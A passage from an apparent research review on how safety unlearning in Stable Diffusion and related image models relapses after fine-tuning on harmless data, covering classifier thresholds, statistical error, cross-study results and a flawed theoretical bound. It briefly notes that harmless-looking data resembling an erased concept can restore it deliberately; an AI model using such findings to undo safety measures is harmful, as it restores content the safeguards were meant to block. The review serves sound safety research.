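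Part of the disagreement arises because researchers differ in how confident NudeNet must be for a detection to count. Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45 when they used NudeNet alone. Farashah and colleagues used 0.6 for most prompts but 0.45 for MMA, following earlier work, so their average over three prompt sets mixes two thresholds. Kil and colleagues chose 0.8 because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower values.

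A detection with a confidence of 0.65 would therefore count in two of these studies but not in the third. A higher threshold removes both false alarms and real detections. The resulting drop in the score depends on the images, so no general formula converts a rate at 0.45 into a rate at 0.8.

Scores also depend on which body parts a study counts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Xiang and colleagues' protocol also counts female breasts, buttocks and the anus, but excludes male chests, underwear and swimwear. For their test on I2P, Farashah and colleagues counted detections of every exposed body part that NudeNet recognises, in men and women. They counted detections instead of images, so one picture can add several to the total.

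For content other than nudity, the main difficulty is deciding how severe an image must be to count as harmful. Kil and colleagues report a "safety rate" that includes both safe images and partial violations. On I2P prompts about self-harm, their method had a safety rate of 58.3 per cent, but only 10.0 per cent of the images were labelled safe. Full violations made up 28.3 per cent, and counting partial violations as harmful too would raise the harmful share to 76.6 per cent.

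Q16, the classifier that Schramowski and colleagues used for most of these categories, has become less popular, but this literature contains little evidence against it. Alam and colleagues dropped it because of an earlier benchmark of image safety classifiers, without testing it themselves. Kil and colleagues object that Q16 doesn't check whether an image is still coherent, so blur or noise can pass as safe. One of their results also suggests that Q16 is unreliable for sexual content. They used the original Stable Diffusion to generate images from the 60 sexual I2P prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity, and Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 68.3 per cent of the images safe or only a partial violation.

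Kil and colleagues also rescored the images from their main experiments with the older classifiers, using NudeNet at a threshold of 0.8 for nudity and Q16 at 0.7 for the other six I2P categories. They warn that a different ranking of the methods wouldn't show which judge is right, because the judges may differ only in how severe an image must be to count as harmful. The same caution applies to their preferred judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. Only human labels can show which judge is right, and Qwen3-VL-8B agrees with people least on harassment, one of the six categories scored with Q16.

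### Correcting a score for classifier error

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct a score. Let $t$ be the true share of harmful images, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the false-negative rate. The classifier flags a share $1-m$ of the harmful images and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the observed score is

$$h = (1-m)\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Solving for the true share gives

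$$t = \frac{h - f}{1 - f - m}$$

With the average error rates from Alam and colleagues, an observed score of 30 per cent becomes $(0.30 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10 - 0.11)$, or about 25 per cent. A score of 10 per cent becomes zero, and anything lower becomes negative, which is impossible. Observed scores under 10 per cent therefore can't be distinguished from zero at these error rates.

The error rates are uncertain. If about 150 of the 250 validation images were safe, as the F1 score implies, the false-positive rate could plausibly be between 6 and 16 per cent. That uncertainty alone means an observed score of 30 per cent could have a corrected value between 19 and 29 per cent.

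The correction also has a more basic problem at low scores. If the classifiers flagged 10 per cent of all safe images, no model could score much below 10 per cent, but SalUn scored 0.2 per cent in the same study. The false-positive rate on SalUn's images therefore can't have been much above 0.2 per cent. Likewise, when Farashah and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts with their unlearned version of Stable Diffusion v1.4, NudeNet made only 8 detections.

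The validation images were probably harder to judge than typical output from these models. If so, 10 per cent is too pessimistic for a model that mostly generates landscapes and clothed people, but may be about right for one that often generates borderline images. The correction is a useful warning of how far off a score of 30 per cent can be, but it doesn't justify dismissing every score under 10 per cent as noise.

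### Why increases are more reliable than levels

An increase in harmfulness holds up better than a single score, provided that the error rates stay the same before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting one observed score from the other cancels the false-positive term, which leaves

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\Delta_h}{1 - f - m}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the observed increase and $\Delta_t$ the true one. With the error rates above, a rise from 12 to 30 per cent is an observed increase of 18 points and a true increase of about 23. The classifiers understate the change by a fifth, but they don't invent one. By contrast, the ratio of the two scores is badly off: the observed score grows by a factor of 2.5, while the corrected score grows from 2.5 to 25.3 per cent, a factor of ten.

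Constant errors don't affect the retained safety gain at all, because it divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor $1 - f - m$ also cancels. If the original model in this example scored 36 per cent, the retained gain is 25 per cent whether it is calculated from observed or corrected scores.

Fine-tuning may break the assumption of constant errors, though, because it changes what the model generates. Alam and colleagues mention beach photography as harmless data that someone might use to fine-tune a model that has unlearned nudity. That model may then start putting people in swimwear into all sorts of pictures, and NudeNet could mistake their bare shoulders and midriffs for nudity, as it did in the FLUX images.

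Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's images are harmful both before and after such fine-tuning, and that the classifier misses 11 per cent of them both times. If its false-positive rate rises from 2 to 8 per cent because the harmless images show more skin, the observed score rises from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. This looks like a relapse of almost six points, although the model is no more harmful than before.

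Fine-tuning on cartoons could also make nudity harder for NudeNet to detect, which would hide a real relapse. The best safeguard is for people to label a sample of images from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which is which. Checking only the images NudeNet flags takes less work and catches false alarms, but it can't reveal an increase in the nudity that NudeNet misses.

### How many images are behind a percentage

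Even a perfect classifier can't give an exact rate from a finite test. In the nudity experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the highest success rate of any attack on their model was 0.1 per cent, on the MMA prompts. That figure is a single image out of about 1,000. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $N$ the number of images. Here it gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3 per cent, which makes no sense at the lower end. The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails when there are only a few flagged images. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent. A second model with five flagged images in 1,000 could have the same true rate.

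A score of zero also leaves room for doubt. If none of $N$ images is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ (with 95 per cent confidence). Several of the standard prompt sets are small enough for this to matter, as the figures for one image per prompt show:

| Prompts | Number of prompts or cases | Effect of one flagged image | Highest true rate that fits a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
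| I2P, all categories | 4,703 | 0.02 points | 0.06% |
| MMA | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.3% |
| P4D, nudity | 151 | 0.7 points | 2.0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 0.7 points | 2.1% |
| Cases in the VisualErase comparison | 118 | 0.8 points | 2.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 1.3 points | 3.7% |
| I2P, 60 prompts from one category | 60 | 1.7 points | 4.9% |

The smaller sets measure a mild relapse poorly. If a model's score rises from 2 to 7 per cent after fine-tuning, 1,000 images from each version of the model give a 95 per cent interval of 5 points plus or minus 1.8, so the increase is clearly real. With 79 images from each, the interval is roughly plus or minus 6.4, and the increase could easily be chance. These intervals treat the two sets of images as independent. Using the same prompts and seeds for both versions usually narrows them, because a prompt that is risky for one tends to be risky for the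 other.

Generating more images per prompt adds less information than the same number of independent images would, because images from the same prompt resemble one another. If their correlation in harmfulness is 0.5, generating ten images for each I2P prompt gives 47,030 images but only as much information as about 8,600 independent ones. New prompts are therefore better than new seeds for estimating how a model responds to risky prompts in general, though neither reduces the classifier's own errors.

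### Different seeds, different scores

Kil and colleagues ran their nudity tests three times. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 had a safety rate of 66.0 per cent on the UnlearnDiff prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. On the P4D prompts, the rate was 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but that estimate is close to what chance alone would produce with so few prompts.

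For their own method, which is nearly always safe on these prompts, the standard deviation was between 0.9 and 2.0 points. This is expected, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has less room to vary. For the same reason, a model that scores close to zero after unlearning will look very stable from seed to seed, and its scores will vary more once some of the harmfulness has come back.

Randomness in fine-tuning also makes the scores vary. Li and colleagues averaged over three runs for this reason, but Alam and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, among the settings they held constant. Generating more images from one fine-tuned model would make its score more precise, but wouldn't show whether a model fine-tuned with another seed would have relapsed further.

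### What output scores can't see

Even an accurate harmfulness score can be a poor measure of what is left in a model's weights. In an extreme example, Kil and colleagues' method steers each picture away from harmful content during generation without changing any weights. It raised the safety rate on the UnlearnDiff prompts from 64.1 to 97.2 per cent, although the underlying model can still draw exactly what it could before.

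Xiang and colleagues looked for remaining abilities more directly with TINA+, a test that uses no text prompt. It uses inversion, which starts from an existing picture and works backwards to find the starting noise from which the model can redraw it. If an unlearned model can still redraw explicit pictures this way, the unlearning has probably cut the connection between the words and the images without removing the model's ability to draw them.

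On ordinary prompts, the paper's protocol found no explicit images from models unlearned with UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, SalUn or STEREO, so all five had perfect output scores. Under TINA+, all five produced recognisable nudity in 41.5 to 47.5 per cent of cases, about as often as the original Stable Diffusion (42.4 per cent).

TINA+ starts from an explicit picture, and some of that picture may survive in the noise, so the test doesn't purely measure what a model has stored. The VisualErase model scored zero, which shows that an explicit starting picture doesn't guarantee a higher score. But the same group developed both TINA+ and VisualErase, and NudeNet still flagged 19.5 per cent of the VisualErase cases.

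Farashah and colleagues examined the text encoder's internal vectors instead. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the vectors of prompts about nudity from those of matching harmless prompts. The more accurate the classifier is, the more information about nudity the layer still contains. They express the result as a distance $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 2 if the classifier separates the prompts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

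TEA lowered this distance at every transformer layer of the encoder, most strongly in the last ones. DES, another method that retrains the text encoder, lowered it less. Yet their output scores on Stable Diffusion v1.4 were nearly the same. Averaged over the three sets of adversarial prompts, 1.14 per cent of the attacks succeeded against TEA and 1.18 per cent against DES.

Even a distance of zero would show only that the text encoder's output no longer differs between the two kinds of prompt. TEA doesn't change the part of the model that generates images, so that part retains whatever it had learned about nudity.

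Neither group fine-tuned its unlearned models to test whether, as one might expect, models that do badly on such internal tests relapse more easily. Farashah and colleagues leave attacks that retrain the weights to future work.

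## Experiments: fine-tuning unlearned image models on harmless data

Four groups fine-tuned unlearned Stable Diffusion models on harmless images and scored them again: Suriyakumar and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Alam and colleagues, and Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. Each group found that some methods relapsed, but the amount that returned ranged from almost none to nearly all of what unlearning had removed. All four tested ESD, so it is the easiest method to compare across studies.

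| Study | Harmless fine-tuning | Test prompts | Classifier | ESD before | ESD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | LoRA, 1,000 steps, images for harmless I2P prompts | I2P, the riskiest prompts on hate, self-harm, violence and harassment | Q16 | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Full, 5,000 steps, Pokémon pictures | Four sets of prompts that can lead to nudity | NudeNet | 11.5% | 17.8% |
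| Li and colleagues | Full, 200 steps, DreamBench++ | I2P, sexual only | NudeNet | 6.8% | 16.6% |
| Alam and colleagues | Full, 10 to 20 passes through 5,000 everyday photographs | ViSU, a set of harmful prompts | NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard | 6.4% | not published |

Scores can't be compared across papers, because the same method scores anywhere from 6 to 55 per cent before any fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues kept only prompts for which Q16 flagged at least 70 per cent of the original model's images, and erased four broad kinds of content at once. The other groups used different prompts and classifiers, and two of them scored only nudity.

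The retained safety gain makes the two studies slightly easier to compare because it measures each model against its own original. The original scored 56.5 per cent in the tests by Kim and colleagues and 36.0 per cent in those by Li and colleagues, so ESD kept about 86 per cent of its gain in the first study and 66 per cent in the second. It lost more in the second study despite much less training. The model was shown 200 images there, at one per step, compared with 20,000 in the first study, at four per step. The data and the test prompts must therefore matter a great deal.

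### Seven methods, four things to erase

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared the widest range of erasure tasks: unsafe content, the 100 celebrities, three objects (cars, ships and birds) and the film character Iron Man. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on other examples of the same kind. They used LoRA for all but the UCE models, which they fine-tuned in full because LoRA had produced no relapse in them. The table gives the percentage of test images that still contained the erased content, before and after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4. SDD is closely related to ESD, and Scissorhands, like SalUn, finds and retrains the most influential weights.

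| Method | Unsafe content | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7 → 84.0 | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 |
| Scissorhands | 40.3 → 84.8 | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 |
| SalUn | 84.0 → 87.2 | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | model unusable | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 |
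| MACE | 27.5 → 31.9 | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 |

Fine-tuning on only about 40 pictures of things like bees, roses and trout restored an ESD model's ability to draw cars, ships and birds almost perfectly. The erased concepts also came back more strongly when ESD had erased more of them at once, which did not happen with any of the other six methods.

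The retained gain can't be calculated because the original model has no score on the unsafe prompts. But the way Suriyakumar and colleagues chose the prompts suggests that it would score somewhere above 70 per cent. If so, ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands lost practically all of their gain, and SalUn had probably removed very little before fine-tuning. SalUn's rise of 3 points is too small to interpret, since its starting score had an error of almost 22 points across three seeds.

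UCE's small rise on unsafe content has a similar explanation. At 64.9 per cent before fine-tuning, it had left most of the harmful output in place, so fine-tuning had less to restore. UCE changes how the model responds to particular words, and most I2P prompts don't contain the words that name the harm. Celebrity prompts always contain the name, and there UCE removed nearly all the unwanted output, almost none of which returned after fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE holds up because it maps the unwanted name directly to something more general, such as "a person". The celebrity results are good evidence for using UCE to erase names, but not for using it to erase violence.

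MACE is the only method in this comparison that removed a good deal of unsafe content and kept it out. Its 4.4-point rise in unsafe content after fine-tuning is within measurement error. But MACE isn't stable in general, since its score on celebrities rose from 4.2 to 39.1 per cent. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that its training stage causes the instability, because MACE edits the words around the unwanted phrase but relies on LoRA training to suppress the phrase itself.

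### The safest model before fine-tuning may not stay the safest

Li and colleagues tested several existing unlearning methods on sexual content, including ESD, SafeGen and AdvUnlearn. They fine-tuned all the weights on harmless pictures of people and artistic styles from each of two datasets, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The original model's inappropriate rate was 36.0 per cent. The retained gains below are calculated from their published scores.

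| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | Gain retained, DreamBench++ | Gain retained, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 75% | 18% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 66% | 48% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 19% | 11% |

AdvUnlearn was much safer than ESD before fine-tuning and remained safer after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, but it was more harmful than ESD after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. A developer who chose between them by their scores before fine-tuning would have picked the worse starting point for someone fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. The ranking also reversed on the unsafe score, which uses different prompts and a different classifier. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, that score was 12.3 per cent for AdvUnlearn and 8.2 per cent for ESD.

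These gains are measured against the untouched original model. In the personalisation tests by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuned original scored between 32.4 and 36.5 per cent. If the reference were in that range, AdvUnlearn would keep between 9 and 19 per cent of its gain on DiffusionDB, and ESD would keep between 40 and 48 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so the reversal doesn't depend on the missing comparison with a fine-tuned original.

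SafeGen's result is less certain because the two measures differ widely. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, it kept only 11 per cent of its safety gain as measured by the inappropriate rate, but 43 per cent as measured by the unsafe score. Both figures are poor, but only the first would mean that the model was almost as harmful as it was before unlearning.

### What SPQR adds to the ranking

Alam and colleagues compared eleven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their main test used full fine-tuning on about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. On their robustness scale, where 0.5 means no change, RECE scored highest at 0.980, followed by UCE, the method it extends, at 0.942. Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn scored lowest, at 0.149 and 0.159.

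The ranking partly agrees with the other studies, with UCE again doing well and AdvUnlearn badly. The clearest disagreement is over EraseDiff, which scored 0.726 but relapsed severely in three of the four tasks that Suriyakumar and colleagues set. They tested only models that could still generate good images after unlearning, whereas the EraseDiff model in SPQR had the worst image quality of the eleven. Such a badly damaged model may have lost abilities that a lightly damaged one would keep.

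Seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5, which by the formula means that fine-tuning made them less harmful. ESD is one of them, with 0.684, although it relapsed in every other study. Everyday photographs may weaken unlearning less than the other datasets do, but another result conflicts with these scores. Alam and colleagues applied some of the unlearning methods again after fine-tuning to see whether that would restore the lost safety. They report that RECE recovered 86 per cent of its original safety level, ESD 81 per cent and Forget-Me-Not 60 per cent. If RECE and ESD had become safer during fine-tuning, they would have had nothing to recover. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for showing whether a method relapsed.

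The ranking also depends on the test prompts. The main scores come from ViSU. On the adversarial Ring-A-Bell set, ESD's robustness drops from 0.684 to 0.020 and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.384, while RECE still scores 0.727. Fine-tuning may have made ESD much more vulnerable to adversarial prompts without much effect on ordinary harmful ones.

### Harmful output returns early

Very little fine-tuning can bring erased content back. Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, then fine-tuned the model with different numbers of steps and images. The erased celebrities appeared in 12 per cent of the test pictures after only 20 steps on 250 images, and in 16 per cent after 1,000 steps on only 50 images. Both more steps and more images increased the share. This test covered only MACE and celebrities, but Li and colleagues also saw the inappropriate rate of standard methods rise within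 the first steps, with large swings between measurements.

Kim and colleagues followed an ESD model more closely as it was fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures. They generated images from one mildly suggestive prompt throughout the fine-tuning. The share that NudeNet flagged rose sharply almost at once, while the images came to resemble the training pictures only gradually. The model therefore began generating nudity again before it had learned the Pokémon style, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

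Kim and colleagues infer from this that the weights first move back towards the original model and only then adapt to the new data. One prompt is weak evidence for that, but the practical risk is clear enough, since a user who stops fine-tuning early because the model hasn't learned the style yet may already have lost much of the safety.

The number of training images affects how unsafe output returns during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned ESD and SDD on between 5 and 848 Pokémon pictures and scored 1,000 generated images at each stage. The share of unsafe images kept growing with large training sets, reaching about 70 per cent in some SDD runs, but with small sets it rose early and later levelled off or fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, as the model increasingly reproduces its few training pictures whatever the prompt. A low score after long training on five images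 may therefore mean only that the model has lost the ability to draw most things, including nudity.

A single score at the end of fine-tuning would not show that early peak. It would also depend on the learning rate, since Kim and colleagues found that harmful output returned sooner at higher rates. Alam and colleagues also found lower robustness at higher learning rates, but the ranking of the methods they tested did not change.

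### Harmless data can be close to the erased content

Kim and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the choice of data, because their three datasets are similar in size and drawing style but differ in content. One consists of Pokémon pictures, which contain no people, and another of pictures from the Naruto series, which show people. The third consists of 1,000 drawings from Danbooru, an illustration website that also hosts explicit material. Kim and colleagues checked by hand that these drawings showed no exposed body parts, but some have sexual undertones.

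They also fine-tuned the original model on each dataset, a comparison that Li and colleagues did not make in their main experiments. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of prompts. In the LoRA columns, both the unlearning and the fine-tuning used LoRA.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | ESD, full | ESD, LoRA | SDD, full | SDD, LoRA |
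|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Pokémon | 47.0 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Naruto | 53.0 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 27.5 |
| Danbooru | 52.5 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 38.5 |

Although none of the fine-tuning images was explicit, every unlearned model relapsed least after training on Pokémon, more after Naruto and most after Danbooru. Compared with the original model fine-tuned on the same data, fully trained ESD kept 82 per cent of its safety gain after Pokémon, 69 per cent after Naruto and 30 per cent after Danbooru.

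Even fine-tuning on Pokémon images undid much of the unlearning for harmful content other than nudity. Kim and colleagues used ESD to erase harmful concepts more generally and scored the result with Q16. Full fine-tuning on Pokémon raised the score from 46.9 to 61.0 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for the original model fine-tuned on the same pictures. ESD had reduced harmfulness less in this test than it did for nudity, and only about half of that reduction remained after fine-tuning.

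The same pattern may explain some of the differences between studies. For unsafe content, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on data from I2P prompts whose images Q16 had never flagged. But all I2P prompts come from searches for risky keywords, so even these harmless ones resemble the test prompts, and the relapse may be larger than most users would see. DiffusionDB, where AdvUnlearn failed, contains images generated by Stable Diffusion users, and I2P prompts also come from Stable Diffusion users.

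Somebody could also fine-tune a model on harmless-looking data to restore an erased concept on purpose. According to Alam and colleagues, *The Illusion of Unlearning* by George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) studies an attacker who knows the erased concept and collects harmless-looking data that resembles it or comes from the same domain. This is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning, so failing it doesn't show that an unsuspecting user would also restore the concept.

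### Captions, and prompts that ask for nothing harmful

The captions seem to matter as well as the pictures. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO photographs with captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. ESD's robustness fell from 0.684 with English captions to an average of 0.291 with the translated ones, and UCE's fell from 0.942 to 0.571, but MACE's rose from 0.657 to 0.756. The results for single languages are erratic. Forget-Me-Not scored 0.710 after fine-tuning with Spanish captions and 0.042 with Hindi ones, and one training seed isn't enough to tell how much of that difference is chance.

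Fine-tuning on artistic or medical images looked safer than fine-tuning on the translated captions. ESD scored 0.606 after fine-tuning on art and 0.697 after fine-tuning on medical scans, and nine of the eleven methods did better with medical images than with art. This could be a real difference in relapse, but a model trained on X-rays for many epochs may start to draw X-rays in response to risky prompts, which would lower any model's harmfulness score. Only a test of the original model fine-tuned on the same scans could settle this, and Alam and colleagues don't report one.

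Kim and colleagues' nudity test results also differ widely between prompt sets, which the averages don't show. After full fine-tuning on Danbooru, ESD's score on one set of explicit prompts rose from 24 to 71 per cent, close to the fine-tuned original model's 77 per cent. On I2P, it rose from 7 to 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the fine-tuned original.

They also tried prompts about ordinary human activities, which shouldn't produce nudity. ESD's score on these rose from 1 to 9 per cent, and the original model's rose from 14 to 23 per cent, so fine-tuning on the drawings probably made both models produce more nudity, or more images that NudeNet mistakes for it. Kim and colleagues warn that NudeNet can mistake balls and fruit for breasts.

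Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for something similar with objects and found that fine-tuned models occasionally drew an erased car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. This happened for at most 0.8 per cent of 2,000 prompts with any unlearning method. It never happened with EraseDiff, Scissorhands or SalUn, although models unlearned with these methods often drew the erased objects again after fine-tuning when prompted for them directly.

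### LoRA is not reliably gentler

Kim and colleagues compared three combinations of full training and LoRA, using ESD for unlearning and Pokémon pictures for fine-tuning. They measured harmfulness by the share of images that NudeNet's classifier rated unsafe and the share in which its detector found exposed body parts. For the original model, these shares were 73.58 and 33.36 per cent.

| Unlearning, then fine-tuning | Rated unsafe | Exposed body parts |
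|---|---|---|
| Full, then full | 9.20% → 13.6% | 1.80% → 2.88% |
| Full, then LoRA | 9.20% → 8.92% | 1.80% → 2.28% |
| LoRA, then LoRA | 3.90% → 20.02% | 0.74% → 5.78% |

The model unlearned with LoRA was the safest before fine-tuning and the most harmful after it. By the unsafe rating, it kept 77 per cent of its safety gain, while the model unlearned with full training kept 93 per cent after full fine-tuning and all of it after LoRA fine-tuning. In the last case, the unsafe rating fell from 9.20 to 8.92 per cent, but this isn't an improvement because the share of images with exposed body parts rose slightly. Kim and colleagues advise against interpreting small differences because NudeNet produces false alarms.

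Matrix rank is a possible explanation. An unlearning edit made with LoRA has a low rank, so another LoRA of the same rank can cancel it exactly. Full unlearning can change a weight matrix in many more directions, and a small LoRA can undo only some of them. Even that may be enough to bring back unsafe images. Suriyakumar and colleagues also applied LoRA to models that ESD had unlearned with ordinary training, and the unsafe score still rose from 54.7 to 84.0 per cent.

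A further experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the second LoRA does learn to cancel the first. They unlearned a model with a safety LoRA, then trained another LoRA on top of it using five pictures of a sneaker. When they added only the sneaker LoRA to the original model, 62 per cent of the images for an explicit prompt were harmful, compared with 32 per cent for a sneaker LoRA trained without the safety LoRA. The pictures cannot account for the difference, so the extra harmfulness must come from training on top of the safety LoRA. Kim and colleagues propose Modular LoRA, which trains the two separately, as a remedy.

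Alam and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that LoRA is generally the least harmful kind of fine-tuning. Six of the eleven unlearning methods were more robust after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, four were less robust, and RECE scored the same. ESD scored 0.684 after full fine-tuning and 0.950 after LoRA, while UCE scored 0.942 after full fine-tuning and 0.819 after LoRA.

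The comparison also isn't fair to full fine-tuning, because the LoRA runs lasted one to three epochs (passes through the data) and the full runs lasted 10 to 20. Some of LoRA's advantage may come from shorter training. The settings in the study by Kim and colleagues instead put LoRA at a disadvantage, because they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, as is usual in practice.

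A larger LoRA has more capacity both to learn the new data and to undo the unlearning. When Alam and colleagues increased the LoRA's size by raising its rank from 4 to 16, robustness on Stable Diffusion v1.5 fell from 0.981 to 0.867 for ESD, from 0.923 to 0.671 for UCE and from 0.194 to 0.061 for AdvUnlearn. Robustness also fell on two newer models.

### Newer image models

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, but the relapse also occurs on v2.1. On that model, Suriyakumar and colleagues measured a rise from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent for ESD on unsafe content. ESD had erased far more from v2.1 than from v1.4, yet after fine-tuning the two models were at nearly the same level. UCE, which had again removed little, rose from 65.2 to 71.5 per cent.

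Alam and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark on Stable Diffusion v2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion v3 and FLUX. The last two are built on transformers. UCE was more robust than ESD on all four models. After fine-tuning on English captions, UCE scored between 0.850 and 0.937, and ESD scored between 0.559 and 0.688. With translated captions, ESD scored close to 0.3 on every model. They tested only these two methods on the transformer models, so there is no evidence on how AdvUnlearn or MACE would behave there.

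Kim and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev] without unlearning anything first. Its developers haven't said how they made it safe, but it rarely draws an artist's signature, even when the prompt asks for one. Before fine-tuning, 3 per cent of images for such a prompt had a signature. After 2,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, which contain no signatures, 25 per cent did. After fine-tuning on Danbooru drawings, about 30 per cent did, but a few of the training drawings are signed.

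They also report more explicit images from FLUX.1 [dev] after 1,500 steps on Pokémon, but they show only selected examples from 100 generated images and give no rate, so the size of the change is unknown. The signatures are better measured, but nobody outside the company knows whether its developers suppressed them deliberately or they became rare as a side effect of other training. The result shows that harmless fine-tuning can bring back something a newer model had almost stopped drawing, but not how well any particular unlearning method would hold up in that model.

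## Theory: why harmful output can return

An unlearned model keeps nearly all of its safety gain after harmless fine-tuning in some experiments and loses most of it in others. A good theory would explain this difference and show whether some relapse is unavoidable. Researchers have studied the overlap between the fine-tuning data and the erased concept, the shape of the harmful loss around the unlearned weights, and how fast a model can relearn.

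### Overlap with the erased concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a diffusion model simple enough to solve on paper. It has no prompts and no layers, only a matrix $W$ that multiplies the noisy image $x_t$ to predict the noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W x_t - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, and $\alpha_t$ runs from near 1 for an almost clean image to near 0 for almost pure noise. (In the denoising loss given earlier, $\alpha_t$ itself multiplied the picture. Here its square root does.)

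A picture is a list of $d$ numbers, so it is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a concept corresponds to some of the directions in that space. Call the erased directions $\mathcal{C}$. The projection $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ and discards the rest. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume perfect unlearning, $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, which means that the model's prediction contains nothing in the erased directions. The gradients of the fine-tuning examples span a second set of directions, $\mathcal{S}$, with projection $P_{\mathcal{S}}$. A "leakage" term measures how much the two sets overlap:

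$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}} P_{\mathcal{C}} P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The result consists of two lower bounds:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla_W L_t \rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\, \Delta W \rVert_F \ge \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t \lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max} + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

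The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first bound concerns the gradient $\nabla_W L_t$. If the gradient has a component in the erased directions, training puts weight back there. The second bound concerns the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$. The bound's denominator reflects the curvature of the loss and contains $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$, the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures in any erased direction. When that variance is small, even a weak gradient can move the weights a long way. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap at all.

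A two-dimensional example shows that the bounds don't support this. Let the horizontal axis stand for landscapes and the vertical axis for the erased concept, and suppose that all the fine-tuning gradients lie along a line 30 degrees above the horizontal. The line overlaps with the erased direction, but the eigenvalues of $P_{\mathcal{S}} P_{\mathcal{C}} P_{\mathcal{S}}$ are $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$ and 0, so $\gamma = 0$ and both bounds guarantee only that a norm is at least zero. Even if the line is vertical, so that the fine-tuning concerns only the erased concept, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so $\gamma$ is still 0. The matrix can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than $\mathcal{C}$ has dimensions, so $\gamma$ is zero unless the developer has erased every direction.

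The obvious repair is to count only eigenvalues for directions within $\mathcal{S}$, which gives 0.25 in the first example. But the repaired term is still zero if even one direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$, and there must be one whenever $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$. The bounds would therefore be uninformative again if the fine-tuning data spanned more dimensions than the erased concept. The repair also breaks a lemma in the proof, because the lemma holds for the original $\gamma$ only when $\gamma$ is zero, as it nearly always is.

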